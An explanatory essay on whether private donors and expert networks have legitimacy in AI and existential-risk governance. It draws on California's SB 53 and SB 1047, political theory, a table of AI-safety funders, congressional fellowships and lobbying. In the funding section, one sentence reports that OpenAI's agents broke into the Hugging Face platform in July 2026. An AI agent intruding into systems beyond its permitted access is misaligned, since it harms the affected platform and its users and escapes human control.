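# Expert networks and private funders in existential-risk governance: who gave them the right to decide?

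## What does it mean to say that funders or experts lack legitimacy?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since the early 2000s, a small community of researchers has studied these risks, and a few wealthy donors have provided much of the money. Members of this community now advise governments, especially on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Critics object that nobody elected or appointed these researchers and donors. In political theory terms, the critics are saying that the funders and experts lack legitimacy, the right to make decisions for others.

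Suppose a donor pays a researcher to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A legislator's adviser cites the estimate in a briefing and drafts a bill. The legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it. Companies must now obey a rule that began with one donor's interest in the subject. At which step did anyone decide for the public?

Something close to this happened in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff briefing for legislators, quoted the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It also cited the centre's statement in which several hundred experts and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Three outside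 advocacy groups sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7 (California Legislature, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

This case only loosely matches the imagined one. Staff did not rely on a probability of extinction, and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, which is far short of human extinction. The legislators and the governor made the decision, and they could have refused. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's advocacy affiliate had co-sponsored. That seems to settle who decided, but it doesn't explain how extinction became a topic for a state legislature at all.

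### The people and the ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper and refined it in 2013. His definition covers extinction and also a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes the field's dominant outlook as unrepresentative of most people's values. It lists several of the field's early backers, including Elon Musk, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, and the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose grant-maker Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

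Here, "the AI safety field" means the researchers, advocates, evaluators and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its early funders and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Some are also longtermists, who believe that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority. People can hold one of these commitments without the others. For example, someone can want dangerous AI models tested to protect people alive now and have no view about the far future, as was presumably true of the labour groups that supported SB 53.

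Political scientists would see an expert network in the existential-risk field. The term describes people linked by shared training, employers, funders and ideas whose advice reaches decision-makers, whether or not anyone directs them. The critics do not need to show a conspiracy, because officials may mistake one opinion for several if their advisers share funders and assumptions.

### Legitimacy, and what people confuse it with

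*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The charge against funders and experts is that they lack legitimacy in the normative sense. A foundation could be widely trusted and still have no right to settle a public question, and a lawful agency keeps its right to decide even after a year of bad press.

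Being legitimate is different from being right. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club, where a member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow them whatever she thinks of any particular rule. They call this a content-independent reason. An expert with an accurate forecast gives other people a reason to believe her, which is less than a reason to obey her, and the difference matters as soon as people disagree about whether the forecast is accurate. The distinction also helps experts, because showing that a risk estimate is badly wrong does not show that the researcher had no right to make it.

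Donors break no law when they pay for policy research, but acting legally is not enough to make them legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an international body is not legitimate merely because states lawfully created it, since many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on.

SB 1047 illustrates the difference between popularity and the authority to decide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the figures deserve some caution. But even if they were exactly right, Newsom was still authorised to veto the bill, and its sponsors could not have brought it into force by citing the poll.

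### Influence, authority and the agenda

Authority is the power to make a decision, while influence is the ability to persuade whoever makes it. A small change in a law's wording can turn one into the other, as the drafting of SB 53 shows. An earlier version let California's Attorney General redefine, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to send them a yearly report with recommendations. Officials may study much the same question under both versions, but under the second they can only advise.

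Persuasion ordinarily requires no mandate. Companies, churches, unions and charities all lobby, and a legislature that listened only to people with a mandate would hear from hardly anyone. SB 1047's opponents relied on persuasion, as its sponsors did. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultancy paper on a California Chamber of Commerce website, predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave, but conceded that the loss was difficult to quantify. Legislators changed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

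Agenda-setting lies between influence and authority. Whoever sets the agenda chooses which problems and options reach the decision-maker. The decision-maker can still say no, but cannot vote for a proposal nobody wrote or weigh a danger nobody studied. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers together at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI, including a warning that its risks could be catastrophic or existential. The state legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 as guiding values for policy. Staff later cited that endorsement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) as part of the case for regulation. Legislators were free to decide both times, but they worked from material that others had prepared.

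A foundation has full authority over its own grants but none over legislation. Its money matters most in influencing which dangers legislators consider. If it pays for ten studies of one danger and none of another, legislators will have more evidence about the first.

AI companies hold more direct authority. Where no law intervenes, they decide whether to train or release a model, and their decisions affect people who never agreed to them. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Musk, whose $10 million gift had launched the institute, signed the letter. Critics make the same complaint about the AI safety field, and any standard of legitimacy should apply to both the field and the companies.

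### Where legitimacy comes from

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that binding decisions should express what the governed prefer. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve alone or through markets.

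Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that effectiveness never fully makes up for a lack of democratic accountability, or the reverse. Even independent central banks, where unelected experts set interest rates, do not rely on effectiveness alone, because legislation normally gives them their purposes and tools, and ordinary legislation can take their independence away. Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so a policy that interferes with life, liberty or property needs a stronger justification than one that leaves everybody slightly better off.

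An expert who says that governments must act because the danger is real is making an output argument. Such arguments are hard to assess for existential risk because, if no catastrophe comes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. The results that would justify the experts may therefore never become visible.

That puts more weight on procedure, which Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, thought Scharpf's pair of concepts left out. She used the term throughput legitimacy for the quality of what happens inside the "black box" between public demands and finished policy, including whether decision-makers answer for their actions, publish information and give organised citizens a hearing. She adds governing with the people to government by and for them. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*,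 point out that good procedure cannot compensate for bad results or missing participation, although bad procedure can discredit either. They also consider procedure indispensable where results are hard to determine in the short term, which is largely true of existential risk. A foundation that published its reasons for every grant and consulted its critics would gain throughput legitimacy, but the public would still have no say over the money.

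Most of this theory grew out of disputes about the European Union, which, unlike the world as a whole, has a parliament and elected member governments. Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, do not require world elections, because no global political structure exists that could run them. They also argue that there is no global public, meaning a worldwide community that agrees on which matters are of shared concern and regularly debates them.

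Their alternative, the Complex Standard, has three parts. First, democratic states should give the institution their continuing consent. Second, the institution should avoid persistent serious injustice, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own rules and goals. Third, it should give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these requirements and to challenge its goals, including the terms of its accountability. The more of the conditions in the second part an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

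In their view, accountability requires a standard of conduct, information, and somebody able to impose a penalty, but an organization can meet these conditions and still be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank answered closely to its largest donor countries, but that did not guarantee that the people affected by its rules would be heard. A research group that answers to a single foundation is open to the same criticism.

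Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits the AI safety field imperfectly, because they had in mind institutions that issue rules and penalize disobedience, and funders do neither. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, asks whether private bodies face different requirements from intergovernmental ones, and proposes that the answer depends on which communities must accept a body's authority and on the wider norms of the time. Keohane later adapted the standard to places with neither strong government nor a genuine democratic public.

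In the Complex Standard, independent researchers and advocacy groups appear mainly as outside critics who hold institutions accountable. AI safety organisations play this role when they scrutinise AI companies. Buchanan and Keohane add that the critics' interests should not coincide too closely with those of the institution they watch. An evaluator that shares donors or staff with the company it evaluates would have trouble meeting this condition. A group that helps to write the rules also needs outside critics of its own.

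### Which public?

California's legislators answer to Californians, but the models they regulate have users all over the world, and a catastrophe would also harm people outside the state. Scharpf described the same mismatch in the 1990s, when the German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for the policy.

One response is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For decisions about human extinction, that includes every living person and perhaps future people, who cannot vote or dismiss whoever claims to speak for them. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, disputes the inference from affected interests to global democracy. In his view, people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough for justice to require a common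 legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty, and international institutions can have some legitimacy through the good they do without being democratic. A technology that could kill everyone would be a hard case for his claim about interdependence.

How legitimate a law or decision is depends on which public counts. SB 53 has strong input legitimacy if the relevant public is Californians, but very little if it is everyone affected. By the second standard, every national AI law and every company's decision to release a model also has very little, so that standard gives no reason to prefer one to another. On the more workable reading, authorisation has to come from publics that already exist, and people outside them are owed reasons and some way to object.

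### Five tests

The theories yield five questions that apply equally to foundations, expert committees, AI companies and government agencies. The answers matter more when the actor has more power. For example, a body that can shut down a company needs authorisation, unlike a researcher who publishes a forecast.

1. Who authorised it? An election, a statute or an appointment by elected officials would count. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, for example, proposed a five-member oversight board, with three members named by the governor and two by the legislature. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both bills, says that SB 53 enacts the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Those experts had a public commission to advise, though none to legislate.

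2. Who can remove it? Voters can dismiss legislators, and legislators can abolish an agency. A donor can end a grant, but the public has no comparable hold over the donor.

3. Are its reasons public? Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who refuses to let a mechanic look at the car. Buyers may fairly assume the worst.

4. Can affected people contest its decisions? A hearing counts if an objection can change the result. SB 53's opponents won a long list of amendments, but they included trade associations with professional lobbyists, and people without lobbyists need a route as well.

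5. Can its mistakes be undone? The legislature returned with a narrower bill a year after the veto of SB 1047, and a foundation can stop renewing a bad grant. Nobody can reverse an extinction, which is the best reason for acting early. Some precautions are hard to reverse too, such as an emergency power that outlives its emergency, and so are some commercial decisions: no company can recall a model once it has let anyone download it.

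## Who pays for work on existential risk from AI?

Most of the grant money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving. They keep their charitable fortune in a foundation called Good Ventures, and Coefficient researches and recommends the grants. In 2025, Coefficient supplied roughly 70% of the money that known grant-makers gave to AI safety.

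Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants for AI risk that Coefficient Giving had made up to that point, and noted that some of it did not concern existential risk. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments for August 2026 alone at $352 million, for technical research, security and building the field's workforce.

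### Counting the grants

The fullest comparison of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small grant-maker in the field, warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The table below uses its November figures and groups the smallest funders together.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
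| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit that does not seek donations |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
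| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| Five smaller funders | $7M | $78M | Various |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72%. For 2026 the total rises to about $1.85 billion and Coefficient's share falls to 54%, largely because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give much more. Both shares are approximate, since some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The 2026 column also includes commitments that will take years to pay out, such as Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety non-profit.

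Manifund took the $409 million from Coefficient's public database, which lists 189 grants worth $324 million from its AI fund and 43 worth $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, whose grants may not all concern AI. The database omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, up to $160 million for a new research non-profit called Resolution. Coefficient's own total for 2025 is $351 million, which covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That figure would put its share at 69%.

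Coefficient also distributes other people's money, which made up over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). But outside donors had until then given mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so Tuna and Moskovitz probably paid for the great majority of the AI grants.

Their money reaches other funders too. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round. Applicants turned down by Coefficient can still apply to Tallinn's fund, but Moskovitz also supplies 46% of the money in that round. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund that started in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 mostly small grants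 since 2017, announced its closure in August.

*Announcing Trace*, which introduced a database of AI safety funding, counts over 700 funders since 2003, but very few of them could replace Coefficient if it withdrew. The Future of Life Institute, which Manifund leaves out of its main table, listed eight grants totaling $7.08 million for 2025. Adding them lowers Coefficient's share by less than a percentage point.

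Some of the money is hard for outsiders to follow. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Longview offers its report on those payments to people considering donating more than $100,000.

### Adding companies and governments

These shares cover grants only. They leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and the budgets of the AI safety institutes that several governments run. They also leave out the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Counting the whole fund, about $36 million, as 2025 spending would cut Coefficient's share from 72% to 68%.

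Company payrolls could make a much bigger difference to Coefficient's share. About $250 million of extra spending by companies and governments would bring it down to half. Five hundred researchers would cost that much at $500,000 each, including salary and computing. The leading companies may well spend more than that between them, in which case Coefficient, the largest donor, pays for less than half of all safety work. It would still be the main source of grants for people the companies do not employ.

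Companies also fund some outside research. Several developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, and it gave more than $5 million to a group of 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

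This funding is small beside the industry's spending on making AI more capable, which Tuna put at hundreds of billions of dollars in Forbes India's *Change agents*. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised about $81 billion, more than 40 times what all the funders in the table expect to give this year.

### Losing a donor overnight

The field has already lost a large donor. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a grant-maker called the Future Fund. By August the fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the fund closed. Many recipients of grants from the previous three months had to return the money to the bankrupt company's estate. A grantee could lose its budget for the next year and owe money it had already spent on salaries.

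Coefficient's grantees face less danger of that kind. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025, so its money no longer depends on the survival of one business. The greater risk is that the donors change their minds. Tallinn's giving has been more exposed to markets. He had linked his five-year pledge to the price of the cryptocurrency ether, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. The formula required $42 million in 2024, and he gave $51 million.

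Tallinn has also pushed recipients to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, but about $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic's IPO has created donors who could outspend Tuna and Moskovitz. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A hostile commentary in Dossier, drawing on the company's prospectus, puts each founder's holding at about 1.4%. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. On those figures, the pledge would be worth about $137 billion. *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026), a regional briefing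 from AI Coachella Valley, had valued it at about $20 billion in January. The increase came from Anthropic's valuation, and no charity received any money because of it.

The pledge is for charity in general, so nobody knows yet how much will go to AI safety. The founders will keep control of Anthropic after giving the shares away, because a company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Dossier describes this arrangement as a way to give away wealth and keep power.

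The OpenAI Foundation's wealth far exceeds its grants. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its grants in 2024 came to $7.6 million. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", a programme that includes model safety, biological threats and the protection of young users, but it gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion that year across all its programmes. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

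Staff at AI companies have also begun to give to a range of causes. Fortune (2026) described how the organisers of a campaign for farm animals, which raised $2.3 million, held informal dinners at AI companies to talk to employees.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the Anthropic and OpenAI flotations would create $370 billion in charitable assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says donors would give nearly $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of that annually. But the consultancy Geneva Global, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, expects payout rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, donors would give $18.5 billion a year. That is still ten times what the funders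 in the table expect to give in 2026, though much of it would presumably go to other causes.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how much those companies are worth. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, and Berger told Smith that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy. If AI shares crashed, the next such grant might be smaller. Fortune reported in December that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price within a week of the flotation but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

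Donors also have a conflict of interest when they own shares in a company that their grantees examine. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. They cannot profit personally, but a higher share price still gives them more to donate. Under a newer, stricter policy, Coefficient by default gives the equity from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so gains on those investments do not add to its budget.

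### Funders with other priorities

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, have formed a $500 million coalition called Humanity AI. That total is more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, but the coalition's first grants came to $18 million. Granted AI's guide, *Humanity AI's First $18M*, lists the coalition's interests as democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, and tells applicants not to present their work as technical AI safety. A researcher who loses Coefficient's support therefore cannot simply take the same project to Humanity AI.

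Astralis is a closer substitute. It funds AI safety and governance, mainly in Europe and Asia, with money from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees.

### How money shapes research without orders

Choosing whom to fund can have much the same effect as telling researchers what to conclude. The evidence is stronger for selection than for any other way that dependence on donors might influence research. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start new organisations and lists initiatives that Coefficient wants to fund.

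Few people decide which work gets funded. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Speed makes sense if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but it leaves outsiders little time to object.

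The Survival and Flourishing Fund involves more people, though the donor, Tallinn, makes the final decision. In 2025 twelve evaluators, three of them anonymous, estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combined these estimates, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts. The fund also set up a separate Fairness Track, whose three evaluators recommended $1.8 million in grants. This was about 5% of the round and less than the $2–4 million the fund had expected.

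Advisers and grantees often come from the same circle. In 2026 the organisation that runs the fund's process asked nine outside groups for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. Four are publicly known, and at least three of them were on the fund's 2025 list of recommended grantees.

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that concentration among AI safety advocacy groups in Washington reinforces itself. The biggest networks build connections and a track record, which help them raise more money, so new donors find few groups with a different strategy. This shows that a small group of like-minded people could pass over better research without noticing, though it doesn't prove that funders have done so.

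Self-censorship is harder to document, because nobody can count the papers researchers decided not to write. In October 2026, however, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." The organisation that runs the fund's process says it does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Other grantees now know that public statements can cost them money, but the case does not show that any of them has suppressed a finding or held back criticism of a donor.

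The evidence about careers is circumstantial. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field. In September 2026 it handed BlueDot its grant programme for people changing careers. Someone trained or funded this way might then join Redwood Research or the research group Epoch AI, both of which Coefficient also funds. A person who fell out with Coefficient would have fewer potential employers, and some of those left would be AI companies. The grants show that a whole career can depend on one donor, but not how many people are in that position or whether it changes what they write.

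Longer grants ease the pressure on researchers to please their funders. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI is worth $68 million over three years, which gives Epoch's researchers some freedom to disagree with their funder, at least until the grant is up for renewal.

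## How do these funders and experts influence government?

The donors who fund AI safety work influence government through grants and seldom lobby legislators in person. The grants pay for advisers on loan to government offices, think-tank research, and advocacy groups that help write bills and organise open letters. AI companies and their investors use the same methods, and in 2026 both sides of the argument over regulation also spent heavily on elections.

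### Advisers on loan

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had used this route, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon fellows went to the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, joined Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for companies working on advanced AI.

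Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two, usually $105,000 a year. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

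Horizon's independence from its first donor is harder to confirm. In a 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect a particular worldview. Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. But Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year, so that money would cover more than four years at the same rate.

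Some fellows have worked on policies that their funders care about. Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credits her with supporting export controls on technology. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped. Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy. None of this reporting shows a fellow changing a senator's mind. By late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows with both parties, nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

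Technology companies helped fund a similar programme. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, had sent six AI fellows to the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. In July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner. He then wrote to friends who ran technology companies, and the fellows were at work by October. AAAS said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they went.

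Horizon contributed $150,000 to the AAAS programme. Heinrich and Rounds took fellows from both Horizon and the AAAS, so each senator had one adviser paid by donors worried about catastrophe and another paid partly by companies that the Senate might regulate. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected to both arrangements because he thought fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest.

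TechCongress comes closer to Stretton's standard. It takes no corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work on only one technology. It has placed 140 technologists in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder, Travis Moore, was a congressional aide when he asked a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because he could find nobody in the building who could. Congress had closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Without outside-funded fellows, many congressional offices would presumably turn to technology companies for help too.

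Senators choose whether to accept fellows and can dismiss them, which gives fellows a stronger claim to legitimacy than lobbyists have. But voters may never learn who pays the fellows. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and thought that funding fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide Open Philanthropy's role.

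### Think tanks and safety institutes

A think tank can supply research and witnesses to every office, while a fellow serves only one. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity to RAND, a research institute that Washington relies on heavily. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend the money as he saw fit. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He became a trustee of Anthropic in September 2023.

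Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. His colleague Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul." Romney heard the argument in public and could have called other witnesses. Matheny's influence on the executive branch was less visible. In October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an action the White House would announce the next week. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, although Matheny had good reason to tell his staff that their work mattered.

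RAND said it had strict rules against letting funders affect its conclusions, though those rules left donors free to choose which subjects to pay for.

Other experts have taken government jobs. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano to head AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where the AI evaluator METR began, and had once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" the British government's work on regulating advanced AI, but it gave no numbers. Such officials have an authority that fellows lack, because a minister or cabinet secretary appoints them and can replace them. Their past employers and friendships therefore matter more, especially if they examine a friend's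 company.

### Writing the bill

Outsiders sometimes give legislators detailed proposals. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He said he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep the document and his name off the internet. RAND explained that the draft was unfinished. But the companies and critics it would affect could not respond to a proposal that congressional staff had already seen. Congress has not enacted a licensing system.

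Anthropic took the same approach in 2026. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before legislators. Evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

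The leak let outsiders object, and at least one clause changed as a result. The objectors were AI safety advocates, and critics would place many of them in the same network as Anthropic.

### Letters and elections

Open letters work by attracting public attention. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction a few months after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and California's legislative staff later cited the statement. In July 2026 some 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow automated AI development. Donors can pay for a letter's website and organisers, but these signatories worked at the companies they wanted to slow down, so the letter is harder to dismiss as something donors bought.

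Election spending puts more direct pressure on legislators. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but must disclose its donors. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and in October 2026 it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, together gave $50 million. The super PAC's candidates included Andy Barr, who was running for the Senate in Kentucky and wants federal law to block state AI rules.

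Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes a federal override of state rules. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may do political work without publishing its donors' names. It supplies most of the money for a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy. The Brockmans and the Andreessen Horowitz donors together gave nearly twice as much as Anthropic is known to have given, but these sums are not final totals for the campaign.

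The effect of this money is unclear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Leading the Future had backed several Republicans in a terrible year for the party, so its results may reveal little about voters' views on AI regulation.

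### Is there a hidden network?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, calls the field the "Doomer Industrial Complex." In November 2025 he claimed that donors linked to effective altruism had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few people.

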